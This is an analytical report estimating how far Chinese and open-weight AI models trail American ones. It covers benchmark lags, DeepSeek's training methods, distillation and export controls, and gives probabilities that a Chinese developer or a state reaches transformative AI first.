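Part of the disagreement is about which date to measure the lag from. The frontier moves in jumps, so a model can match a level that others reached long ago but surpassed only recently. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and on Epoch's scores no model clearly beat it until Gemini 3 Pro in November. CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5 measures from August and gives a lag of eight months. Epoch's rule would measure from November, when GPT-5's level was last the frontier, and give about five. The choice of date doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because CAISI also fitted trend lines through each country's best models, and those are about eight months apart too. But it helps explain why Epoch's open-weight lags look so short. The average open-weight gap in early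 2026 was eight points, which is almost seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. It grows by a month every month until the follower releases something better, and then it drops. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) dates GLM-5.3 to August, when the models closest to it on Epoch's cyber index were roughly four to five months old. By late October they were six to seven months old. AISI measures the lag between release dates, so its estimate of four to seven months differs less from Epoch's six to seven than it appears to.

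The gap can disappear when a benchmark is too easy. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 came out in the same month, and in CAISI's tests both scored 96% on problems from a Princeton mathematics competition for schools. But V4 scored 46% to GPT-5.5's 79% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and 32% to 71% on a set of hacking challenges. School mathematics no longer separates strong models, so an average that includes many such tests will show a small percentage gap even when one model is far ahead on harder tasks.

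Training aimed at well-known tests may also make the gap look smaller. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, V4 scored 74%, five points below Claude Opus 4.6. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published, V4 was 16 points below. The wider gap on PortBench is weak evidence of training for the public test, because OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini scored almost the same as V4 on both (73% and 41%). PortBench may simply be better at telling models apart. Better evidence is that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, which supports Epoch's suspicion that their developers train harder for public tests.

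Chinese developers have been strongest in coding, so a comparison based on coding understates their overall lag. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability fell between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which would have put it at most two months behind. CAISI's figure for the overall lag was six months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

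Finally, release dates don't account for models that companies keep to themselves. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before selected partners did and more than three months before the public got Claude Fable 5, a model of similar ability. If Chinese laboratories publish their models as soon as they finish them, the true lag could be several months longer than release dates suggest. But they must have some unreleased models too, and outsiders don't know how long they hold models back compared with companies like Anthropic.

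### Kimi K3 and the case that the gap had closed

The best evidence that China had nearly caught up was Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model yet. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that K3 beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluator Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). K3 also finished above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until the previous month, in Arena's general text ranking while costing 40% less.

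Moonshot's K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind two models that were 37 and seven days old. scaling01 calculated that K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on that index. K3 also matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, a skill that speeds up AI research. Outsiders ran the Arena and Artificial Analysis tests, so Moonshot's choice of benchmarks can't explain those results.

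Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI". According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, he argued that K3 had overturned the conventional view that Chinese models were six to eight months behind. He sounded less certain when he told Chow, whose newspaper belongs to Moonshot's competitor Alibaba, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

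The case weakened as evaluators tested a wider range of skills. Moonshot had published results on 35 benchmarks, 24 of which tested vision or multi-step tasks. None tested cybersecurity, chemistry or very long documents, and few tested mathematics. Even on this selection, K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12. The Artificial Analysis index is weighted similarly, with 58% on multi-step tasks and short coding problems. In Epoch's first results on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

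scaling01 combined these and other scores into a preliminary ECI estimate of 155.5, with a 90% range of 153.9 to 158.2. That placed K3 between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, or 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The forward-looking lag was longer. scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview's score at 161 and projected that Chinese models would reach it in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic gave it to partners.

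The British and American institutes tested K3's hacking skills within a week of its announcement. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used 41 real flaws in the software that runs code inside Chrome. The most capable American models used about 20 of them to take full control of the target, while K3 did so with none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. K3 beat GLM-5.2 on both tests. The institutes called these results preliminary because they had run only a few benchmarks.

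K3 was therefore close to the frontier in coding and some multi-step tasks, but four to five and a half months behind overall. That lag is shorter than Epoch's long-run average, and together with CAISI's results for V4 and GLM-5.2, it suggests that Chinese developers gained ground between April and July. But by mid-September, newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX had pushed K3 down to ninth place on the Artificial Analysis index, according to the Korea Times.

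### The nine-month reports

The late-November reports of a wider lag followed news of delays. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources saying that Z.ai has missed the planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5. Moonshot usually takes six months between major models, but expects to take 12 or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. One source thought Kimi K4 might not appear until about mid-2027.

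Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated that open-weight models were three to six months behind in September. A Tom's Hardware article suggests that restrictions on chips and on copying from American models could extend that lag to nine months, but it gives no calculation, so the figure is a guess about the future. The article also describes Epoch's six-to-seven-month gap in cybersecurity as a gap in intelligence generally.

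Still, a lag of nine months isn't absurd. scaling01 placed Kimi K3 between two models that OpenAI released on 5 February and 5 March. If no Chinese developer had improved on K3 since July, the lag at the end of November would have been between nine and ten months. Moonshot and Z.ai have both released newer models, so the real figure is probably lower, though perhaps not by much. Moonshot's latest, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, 28% below Claude Fable 5.2's 65. About two months earlier, Bloomberg Intelligence reported a gap of 3%. The two percentages come from different calculations, and Artificial Analysis has recently revised its index, so they don't show that the lag has grown ninefold.

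Other autumn estimates are more moderate. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six to seven months behind, and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months across dozens of tests. Both may draw on the same scores, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence. A range of six to nine months seems fair for late November, with seven as a reasonable single estimate.

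### Chinese and open-weight are different categories

The leading Chinese models have nearly all been open-weight while the leading American ones are closed, so writers often use "Chinese" and "open-weight" interchangeably. The overlap is recent and may not last. In 2024 an American open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, came close to the lead. This helps to explain why Epoch AI found an average open-weight lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, but an average Chinese lag of seven months over almost the same period. The open-weight estimate also used a more generous rule for ties, which shortened the measured lag.

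Exceptions today include closed Chinese models and open-weight American ones. Alibaba offers its large Qwen 4 model only through its own service, and did the same with Qwen3-Max in 2025. OpenAI and Google have published weaker open-weight models alongside their closed flagships. Among small open-weight models, the American Inkling 2 Mini has the same Artificial Analysis score as Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B.

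The two lags can also move independently. If an American company published the weights of its best model, the open-weight lag would fall to zero, but Chinese developers would be as far behind as before, at least until they learned from it. If Moonshot and Z.ai stopped publishing their models, the open-weight lag would grow even if Chinese research sped up. Evaluators would also find that research harder to follow, because they could no longer download new models and run them on their own servers, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

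An estimate of who reaches transformative AI first should use the lag of Chinese models rather than that of open-weight models, because a developer has its model before it releases the weights. Someone who downloads the model can't be first unless they improve it enough to cross the threshold themselves. Open-weight models matter more for how widely the gains spread afterwards.

### Who is ahead now

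American developers almost certainly have the most capable models today. Every time-based measurement in the table, including DeepSeek's own statement, puts Chinese or open-weight models behind, and K3 ranked third overall in its best week. A Chinese developer could be ahead only if it had an unreleased model more than half a year ahead of anything it has published. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research centre GovAI, points out that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown China months behind, while the belief that it is about to win has persisted.

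The probability that a Chinese developer will overtake the leaders before anyone reaches transformative AI depends on how fast each side improves from here, as the invented followers with identical lags show, and on why Chinese developers have kept so close. Measuring the lag doesn't establish either. Extending past trends doesn't settle the question, because the result depends on the index. In July, scaling01 fitted trend lines to both major indexes. On the ECI, the Chinese trend line never caught up with the American one. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese models were projected to pass American ones in late 2027, and Moonshot alone was projected to pass Anthropic in February 2027. In late November, less than three months before that February date, Moonshot was 18 points behind.

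## What DeepSeek's catch-up shows about overtaking the leaders

Chinese developers have stayed about seven months behind American ones despite having far fewer chips. Either they will pull ahead once they get more chips, or they are close only because they copy the American developers and may never overtake them. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek is the best case for judging which is true, because it caught up unusually fast and published how it did so.

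### How DeepSeek built V3 and R1

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. It trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Nvidia made the H800, a version of its H100 with slower links between chips, to comply with American export rules.

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, about 5.5%, on each token (a word or piece of a word), because part of the network consists of many "experts" and each token goes to only a few of them. This design wastes hardware when some experts get too many tokens and others too few, so after each training step DeepSeek made the overloaded experts slightly less likely to receive tokens and the underused ones slightly more likely. V3 also keeps a compressed record of earlier tokens, which saves memory when the model is running. During training, DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic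 with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. It also arranged the work so that chips exchanged data while calculating, which helped make up for the slow links between them.

R1 followed in January 2025. OpenAI had introduced reasoning models in September 2024 without publishing its training method. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how DeepSeek found one that worked. They started with V3's base model, which had learned to predict text but not yet to answer questions, and gave it problems whose answers a computer could check. The model made 16 attempts at each problem and earned rewards for correct answers in the right format. Training a model with rewards in this way is called reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's version, GRPO, scores each attempt against the others:

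advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16 attempts) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, and four of the 16 attempts are correct. The correct attempts then have an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. An older method, PPO, needs a second model to estimate how well each attempt is going. GRPO avoids the computation that model requires.

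After 10,400 training steps, the model solved 77.9% of the problems in a 2024 American school mathematics competition, up from 15.6%. Nobody had shown it how to reason, but its answers grew longer and it began to go back over its own work. The answers from this version, R1-Zero, were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore started again from V3's base model, training it first on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and then with reinforcement learning. It then had the model write many solutions, kept about 600,000 good ones, added 200,000 examples of writing and other tasks, and trained on all of them. A final round of reinforcement learning produced R1.

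### What the $6 million covers

Early reports claimed that DeepSeek had done this on a budget of about $6 million. V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours to train, which DeepSeek priced at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, or $5.576 million. Guo and colleagues put the extra cost of R1 at $294,000, which brings the total to $5.87 million. A developer that already knew exactly what to do would pay roughly that much to rent the chips for the final training runs. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* acknowledges that the V3 figure excludes earlier research and test runs.

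AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks the real cost was probably closer to $1.6 billion. At $2 an hour, that would pay for 800 million chip-hours, enough to train V3 almost 290 times, so it can't be the cost of training one model and presumably covers the hardware DeepSeek used for all its work. This larger figure is the better guide to what a new competitor would have to spend, while the smaller one is closer to what an established laboratory would spend on repeating DeepSeek's method.

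DeepSeek's efficiency was still impressive. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations and speculates that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as many, though it thinks R1's cheapness is often overstated. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, rates R1's reasoning as comparable to o1's. R1 came out four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models and only a month after the full version of o1.

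DeepSeek's R1 was strongest in subjects where a computer can check the answer. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it was not much better than DeepSeek's earlier V3 model at software engineering, because testing such work took too long for large-scale reinforcement learning. R1 still left China behind the leaders on Epoch's general index.

DeepSeek has since become one of several strong Chinese laboratories. Its V3.2 model, released in December 2025, scored 144.6 on the ECI in Epoch AI's comparison of the US and China, 7.4 points below GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI released ten days later. That gap equals over six months of progress at the current pace. In April 2026, the US government's evaluators put V3.2's successor, V4 Pro, about eight months behind. By June, attention had shifted to another Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*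 (2026) credited with matching Claude Opus 4.8 at multi-step tasks. In July, it shifted to Moonshot's Kimi K3.

DeepSeek may have helped its rivals overtake it by publishing its methods and weights. Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, said in January 2026 that DeepSeek's arrival had ended the contest over chatbots and that his company had bet on coding instead, according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. DeepSeek shows that a follower can copy a breakthrough within months, but it did not take the lead, and other developers soon followed it.

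### How followers keep up

*Fast following* means keeping close to a leader by using what the leader has already shown. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, compares it to drafting in cycling, where a rider saves energy by riding close behind another. Nearly all of the several ways to do it work better for catching up than for overtaking.

Ideas are the easiest thing to copy. A follower can read papers, study how a rival's model behaves, or just learn that something is possible. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months despite limited public information. Leaders can also copy followers, so American laboratories can use DeepSeek's published methods on many more chips than DeepSeek has.

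Researchers also take ideas with them when they change employers. Yao Shunyu, now a leading AI researcher at Tencent, used to work at OpenAI. But the leaders can usually pay more. Epoch AI puts typical pay for a junior researcher at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. It also finds that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

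*Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It can happen by accident. Guo and colleagues found many answers written by OpenAI's models among the web pages used to train V3, and acknowledge that V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. Distillation can also be deliberate and large in scale. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

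A follower doesn't need that much data to benefit from distillation. Epoch AI calculates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, while MiniMax may have taken 100 billion from Claude. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models made by Alibaba. On a set of difficult science questions, the largest of them scored 62.1% and the smallest 33.8%, compared with 71.5% for R1. None of them beat R1 on the three tests that Epoch lists. Distillation can't replace all the trial and error by which a model learns to handle new situations, so the follower still needs its own reinforcement learning.

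A follower can also save money by waiting. Leading laboratories pay high prices for new datasets and the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, and ChinaTalk notes that suppliers often sell the same material for much less a few months later.

A laboratory could close the gap fastest by stealing a rival's trained parameters. It would immediately have an equally good model, but would then have to improve it with its own compute while the rival worked on the next one. If the stolen model were already transformative, the rival would still have reached transformative AI first.

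Only original research can put a follower ahead, as Epoch AI argues. Copying can still make overtaking easier, because it frees compute for the follower's own experiments and narrows the gap. A developer two months behind needs a smaller breakthrough to take the lead than one a year behind.

### The compute gap and export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. It can do this because nearly all of them come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, which depends on equipment from America and its allies. China has still obtained many chips through loopholes and smuggling, and its companies also rent chips abroad. AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies.

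Estimates of the resulting gap in compute between the United States and China range from 5-fold to 100-fold, partly because they compare different things. AI Futures Project estimates that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China 15%, a fivefold difference. The gap between individual companies is larger. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that American compute might be 10 to 100 times China's.

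In the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, Lin also says that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of compute into research on their next generation of models, while his company uses most of its compute to serve existing customers. The gap in research compute may therefore be even larger than the gap in chips.

### How much of the lead distillation recovers

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has estimated how far behind China would be if it couldn't distil American models. According to ChinaTalk, the estimate assumes that leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. IFP calculates that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves a lag close to the one evaluators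 measure.

A simple formula makes it possible to check the step from 16 times to 13 months. Let *R* be the leader's compute advantage, and let *g* be the yearly growth in effective compute, which is the amount of hardware multiplied by how efficiently developers use it. If both sides have equally good methods and grow at the same rate, the follower's lag is the time in which effective compute grows *R*-fold:

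lag in months = 12 × ln(*R*) / ln(*g*)

A lag of 13 months with *R* at 16 means *g* is about 13, which is reasonable. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that better methods alone make training about 3.5 times as efficient each year, so hardware would have to grow 3.7-fold a year to supply the rest. If hardware grew only 2.5-fold, the lag would be 15 months.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates much faster efficiency gains. It finds that the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how it averages the data. Its author expects about 20-fold over the next year. With hardware growing 3.7-fold, a 20-fold gain would make the lag just under eight months. This doesn't necessarily contradict IFP, because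 later models that reach an old standard with less compute may have done so partly by distillation. The 20-fold rate probably already includes some of the copying that IFP subtracts separately.

On IFP's figures, the 6.5 months recovered through distillation are equivalent to a fourfold increase in compute. Epoch AI similarly guesses, with low confidence, that using rivals' models shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. But both estimates rely partly on DeepSeek's experiments with distilling R1, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The table applies the same conversion to other compute ratios.

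| American compute advantage | Lag without distillation | Lag if distillation is worth four times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 7.5 months | 1 month |
| 10 times | 10.8 months | 4.3 months |
| 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 100 times | 21.6 months | 15.1 months |

The estimate depends heavily on which ratio is right. It also assumes that every laboratory turns compute into capability equally well, which is false. xAI has had far more chips than DeepSeek, and Meta has had enough money to buy them, yet neither has held the lead.

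ChinaTalk estimates that fast following shortens China's lag by more than 6.5 months in total, because distillation is only one part of it. It also adds two months to the measured seven-month lag, because American laboratories hold their best models back for longer. If both adjustments are right, China would be at least 15.5 months behind without fast following, compared with ChinaTalk's headline figure of 13 to 14.

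IFP also advocates tighter chip controls and government help against distillation, and a large estimate of distillation's value supports that position. The figure fits the measured lag fairly well, so IFP's advocacy isn't a reason to dismiss it, but 6.5 months is better treated as the middle of a range from perhaps three to ten months.

### Attempts to stop distillation

American companies and officials acted against distillation in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automated filters to detect attempts to extract it. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers now collect 90% to 99% less data. OpenAI says its testers now recover hidden reasoning in under 1% of attempts, down from 54%. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) lists a White House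 policy memorandum, legislation in both houses of Congress, and a joint mechanism through which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google coordinate their defences.

Even a 90% cut in the tokens distillers collect might not be enough. If MiniMax did collect 100 billion tokens, a tenth of that would still be 10 billion, more than twice what it takes to distil R1. A 99% cut would leave 1 billion, which would probably hinder distillation. But distillers can collect more. Anthropic's disclosure in February covered 16 million exchanges by three companies, and a campaign by Alibaba that came to light in September involved 151 million.

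Hiding a model's reasoning doesn't hide its actions. When a developer uses Claude to write software, Claude's edits and commands appear on the developer's computer, where anyone collecting training data can record them. Chinese laboratories can then run the code and train on the examples that work. Researchers have also trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Customers in China can buy access through resellers that route their requests abroad, and some resellers sell the resulting conversations as training data. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards.

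Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in these accusations, because the companies they accuse sell cheaper competing models and restricting those companies would protect their own sales. Anthropic's policy paper on 2028 urges America not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Almost all the figures on the scale of distillation and how well the defences work come from the two companies' own records. Their claim that large-scale distillation happened is probably sound, because only they have those records and they have named accounts and companies, which gives others something to dispute. It is less certain how much the distillation helped.

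Sources also disagree about how to describe distillation. Toner describes the companies' complaint as being about a breach of their terms of service, which is a contractual matter. Fudan University's article calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique and objects to treating it as theft. CNAS (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, treats it as a threat to national security. The report warns that each distilled generation gives Chinese developers lasting gains just as AI is beginning to speed up AI research.

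### The case for a Chinese lead

China has over four times America's population and produces twice as many doctoral graduates in science and engineering. AI Futures Project replies that America recruits worldwide, and that researchers without enough chips can't test their ideas. In its model, multiplying the research workforce by 1,000 and making every member as good as the best human researchers speeds up progress only 25-fold. The group concludes that a two- to fourfold Chinese advantage in talent would hardly matter.

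That conclusion is too strong. If research speed rises as a power of workforce size, and a 1,000-fold increase in the workforce gives a 25-fold speed-up, then doubling the workforce speeds up research by up to 38%, and quadrupling it by up to 91%. Those would be large gains if China had such an advantage. The better reply is that it probably doesn't, because American laboratories can outbid Chinese ones for many of the best researchers, including Chinese researchers.

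A shortage of chips might also make Chinese laboratories more inventive. Lin argued at the January conference that a laboratory with few chips has to design its methods and hardware together, while a rich one has little reason to. V3 is good evidence for this. But Epoch AI points out that many of the most notable innovations, including reasoning models, came from the companies with the most compute, and that some methods save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. An efficient method that DeepSeek publishes may therefore help OpenAI more than it helps DeepSeek.

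Yao named electricity and infrastructure as strong Chinese advantages at the same conference. AI Futures Project accepts this but argues that electricity is useful for AI only to those who have chips to power. The group expects America to find enough electricity for the chips it will have by 2027 or 2028. China's advantage will matter more if chips become plentiful in China and electricity becomes scarce in America.

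China's ability to make its own chips may be the most important uncertainty. The most advanced chips require machines that only the Dutch company ASML has built, and Chinese factories without them have lower yields. According to an analysis cited by AI Futures Project, a Huawei system needs about twice as much silicon as Nvidia's equivalent for the same performance. The group expects China to make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if America enforces its controls poorly, and in the late 2030s if it enforces them well and extends them to chipmaking equipment.

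AI Futures Project's argument that America will win depends on when AI starts to improve itself rapidly. In its scenario, China is three to six months behind through 2028, even after concentrating most of its chips in one national project and stealing American secrets. With weak controls, the group thinks America's lead could shrink to almost nothing by 2030. If rapid self-improvement starts only in the 2030s, the group thinks China will be in a strong position.

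An American slowdown could bring that about in two ways. The more obvious is that Chinese developers would keep working while American ones waited. ChinaTalk argues that this danger is smaller than it appears. If American laboratories released each model six months later but kept up their research, Chinese developers would wait six months longer for models to distil, and the real gap might not change much. Limits on American compute would shrink the lead, though ChinaTalk doubts they would eliminate it. By the formula above, halving American compute eventually shortens the lead by about three months, or half, and cutting it by three-quarters removes all 6.5 months.

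A slowdown would also postpone transformative AI to a time when China may have more chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* examines a scenario based on OpenAI's forecast that its compute spending will grow more slowly. In that scenario, AI that can complete half of all month-long tasks arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. The paper calls the scenario mainly illustrative, but it shows how a delay could extend the race past 2030, when AI Futures Project's forecast becomes much less favourable to America.

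Somebody might also discover a method that needs much less compute. Epoch AI doesn't rule out a compute-poor laboratory competing at the frontier after a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models. American companies would probably copy the method within months, as Chinese companies copied o1, but a lead of a few months at the right moment would be enough to reach transformative AI first. But a Chinese laboratory may not be the one to make the discovery. Yao thinks Chinese teams are very good at improving on a proven method and less willing to bet on an unproven one. According to Geopolitechs, he also told the conference that OpenAI was the company most likely to introduce the next big change of method.

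### From lag to probability

A simple way to turn a lag into a probability is to assume that it changes at random. Suppose it starts at seven months, and each month it grows or shrinks by an independent random amount with an average of zero and a standard deviation of *σ* months. After *T* months, the chance that the follower is ahead is:

chance of being ahead = Φ(−7 / (*σ*√*T*))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With *T* at 24 and *σ* at 1, the lag has a standard deviation of 4.9 months. To overtake the leader, the follower needs the lag to fall at least 1.43 standard deviations below its average, which has a probability of 8%.

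| Time until transformative AI | *σ* = 1 month | *σ* = 1.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2% | 9% |
| 2 years | 8% | 17% |
| 3 years | 12% | 22% |
| 4 years | 16% | 25% |
| 5 years | 18% | 27% |

The historical record fits the first column better. China's lag ranged from four to 14 months over the three years to December 2025, a spread of ten months. Over the same period, a random process with *σ* at 1 would typically have a spread of eight to ten months, and one with *σ* at 1.5 a spread of about 13 or 14. The two-year figures also depend on the starting lag, and fall to 3% and 11% if the true lag is nine months because of unreleased American models.

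The figures in both columns are probably too high, because the model assumes that the last few months of a lag are as easy to close as the first few. A developer 14 months behind can recover quickly by copying, as China did after May 2024, but one that is two months behind has little left to copy and must make its own discoveries. If the lag keeps returning to seven months and usually stays within about three months of that, the chance that China is ahead on any given date is about 1%.

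Compute limits also lower the odds of overtaking. If a growing gap in chips adds a tenth of a month to the lag every month, the two-year figures fall from 8% and 17% to 3% and 10%. If Chinese chip production or an American slowdown instead shortens the lag by a tenth of a month every month, the figures rise to 17% and 27%. The model leaves out sudden jumps, and a breakthrough worth six months could put China ahead at once.

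If the spring gets a 60% weight and the random model 40%, using the middle of the two columns for the random model, the chance of a Chinese lead is about 5–6% in two years and 9% in four. AI Futures Project's warning about 2030 justifies raising the four-year figure. A 10% chance that the American lead will have vanished by then, leaving the two sides with even odds, would bring it to about 13%. Reasonable starting values are therefore 5% if transformative AI arrives in late 2028 and 13% if it arrives in late 2030. The 60% weight and the 10% chance are judgements, and someone who expects the export controls to fail should use much higher numbers for 2030.

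At the January conference, the moderator asked for the probability that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years, which means between early 2029 and early 2031. Lin answered 20% and added that this "is already very optimistic", according to ChinaTalk's translation. Geopolitechs also gives 20%, but press reports put his estimate slightly lower. Liu's *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals* quotes him as saying "Below 20 percent", and The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* has "less than 20 percent". eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* attributes the estimate to researchers from several companies, but in both transcripts Lin is the only panellist to give a number. Yao thought the probability was quite high.

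Lin knew Chinese research from the inside, and he began his answer by saying that speakers at such events aren't supposed to pour cold water on everything. He was also short of chips, and the moderator closed the panel by appealing for more money and compute for Chinese AI, an appeal that a gloomy forecast supports. He was asked about which company leads, and a company can lead in 2030 whether or not anyone has reached transformative AI by then. If 20% is very optimistic for some date between 2029 and 2031, 13% for late 2030 is at least close to what he seems to have meant.

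## Whether a state could be first or take over the leader

The estimate so far assumes a race between companies, but a government could also come first. It could build transformative AI itself, as the United States built the atomic bomb. It could give a national company money and chips to build it. Or it could take control of a private company that is close to success. A late takeover is the biggest threat to existing pledges, because a company could do all the work under a pledge and then have no say in who gets the gains.

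Here, a government has taken over a company when it decides who benefits from the company's most powerful system, whether or not it owns the company. Buying a few shares or delaying a release doesn't count as a takeover.

### The American programme

President Trump created the Genesis Mission, the US government's main AI programme, by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy runs it to speed up scientific research. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 agencies have committed over $5 billion, and that companies have added $2.5 billion in compute, access to models and other help. The White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and both chambers refused. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work.

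Anthropic has $70.7 billion in payments due within a year, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. At that rate, the Senate's $468 million would cover two and a half days of Anthropic's payments, and the agencies' $5 billion would cover about four weeks.

The difference in hardware is just as large. The first supercomputer dedicated to Genesis, Lux, opened in November with just over 4,000 AMD chips, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026). Lux can do about as much 8-bit arithmetic, which is common in AI, as 10,000 Nvidia H100s. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, or 170 times as many, and Genesis gets only half of Lux's time.

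Argonne National Laboratory wants to build a centre with 100,000 processors. Smith (2026) reported in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* that in July the laboratory was still asking companies how they might help, and that it expected private investors to provide at least $6 billion for the first phase. Even if each processor matched five H100s, the centre would have less than a third of the compute that OpenAI had a year ago.

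More money alone wouldn't make Genesis a contender, because its projects aren't meant to produce a frontier model. Researchers are using Lux to design fusion plants, develop alloys and forecast river flows. Executive Gov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026) describes similar work on rare-earth elements, RNA and particle accelerators, at an average of $13 million a project. For general-purpose AI, the programme relies on the leading companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are contributing tools or computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*).

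Karnofsky's detailed definition of transformative AI includes systems that can do all the work of human scientists in developing a transformative technology, so a science programme could in principle produce transformative AI. But if Genesis did so with a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, that company would probably have had the system first.

Governments used to own most AI supercomputing capacity, but companies now do. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the public sector's share of AI supercomputer performance fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in 2025, while companies' share rose from under 40% to about 80%. The true shift may be larger, since companies are less likely to publish details of their machines.

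A government is unlikely to be running a secret project near the frontier, because it would need hundreds of thousands of chips from a few suppliers, as much electricity as a city, and researchers whose colleagues would notice that they had left. A classified version of a company's model, however, is quite plausible.

### China, the Gulf and Europe

China's AI Plus policy, which its State Council published in August 2025, mainly promotes the use of AI. It sets targets of 70% adoption for AI agents and devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Qian argues that foreigners often mistake the ambitions in such documents for achievements.

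The state's money is more important. Wang, in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, reports that over the past 18 months Beijing has launched national AI funds and committed hundreds of billions of yuan to AI ventures. A total of 500 billion yuan would be about $70 billion, roughly what Anthropic must pay in one year, and China's funds are spreading their money over many companies. Foreign investors' share of the value of Chinese venture deals fell from 54.8% in 2018 to about 20% in 2023, leaving start-ups more dependent on the state. Chen (2026), in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, describes the government as the country's largest technology investor.

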